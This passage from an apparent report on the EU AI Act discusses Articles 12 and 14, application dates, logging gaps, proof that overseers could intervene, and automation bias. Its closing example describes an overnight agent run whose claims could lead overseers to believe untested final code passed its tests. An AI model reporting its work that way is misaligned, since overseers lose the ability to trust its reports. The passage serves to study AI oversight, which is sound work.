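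| Products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, and their safety components | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems already on the market and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The amendment did not change the wording of either article, but it lets the European Commission limit how they apply to some products whose safety laws give equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones.

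Neither article mentions grades of evidence. Article 12 does not specify who must write the log, whether anyone else must keep a second record, or what an operator should report when a log is lost. A harness log that the agent's operator controls could satisfy Article 12. Technical standards may fill some of these gaps, and firms that follow the official ones will be presumed to comply. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one official standard as published, on quality management.

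Article 14 sets demanding requirements for what overseers must be able to do but doesn't specify how to prove that those requirements are met. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) argues that an ordinary log, which shows that an action ran and when, is not enough to establish whether a person was able to intervene. The record must also show that someone had the authority to stop the action and enough time to use it. Janssen plans to test this argument by giving three groups of experts progressively richer records of the same cases, but has not yet reported results.

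The duty on automation bias is even harder to check. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) describe it as a duty on providers to enable awareness of the bias, which is less than ensuring that overseers avoid it. A provider might meet that duty with a training slide. Zhao points out that a log of approvals doesn't show whether the approver understood the system's limits or was alert to over-reliance.

The duty to enable correct interpretation is more useful to regulators, because a firm can measure whether people read its reports correctly. For example, the firm could show overseers the five claims from the overnight run and ask whether the final version of the code has passed all its tests. The right answer is that nobody has tested that version. If most overseers answer yes, the firm has evidence that its wording is misleading, and can revise it and ask again.
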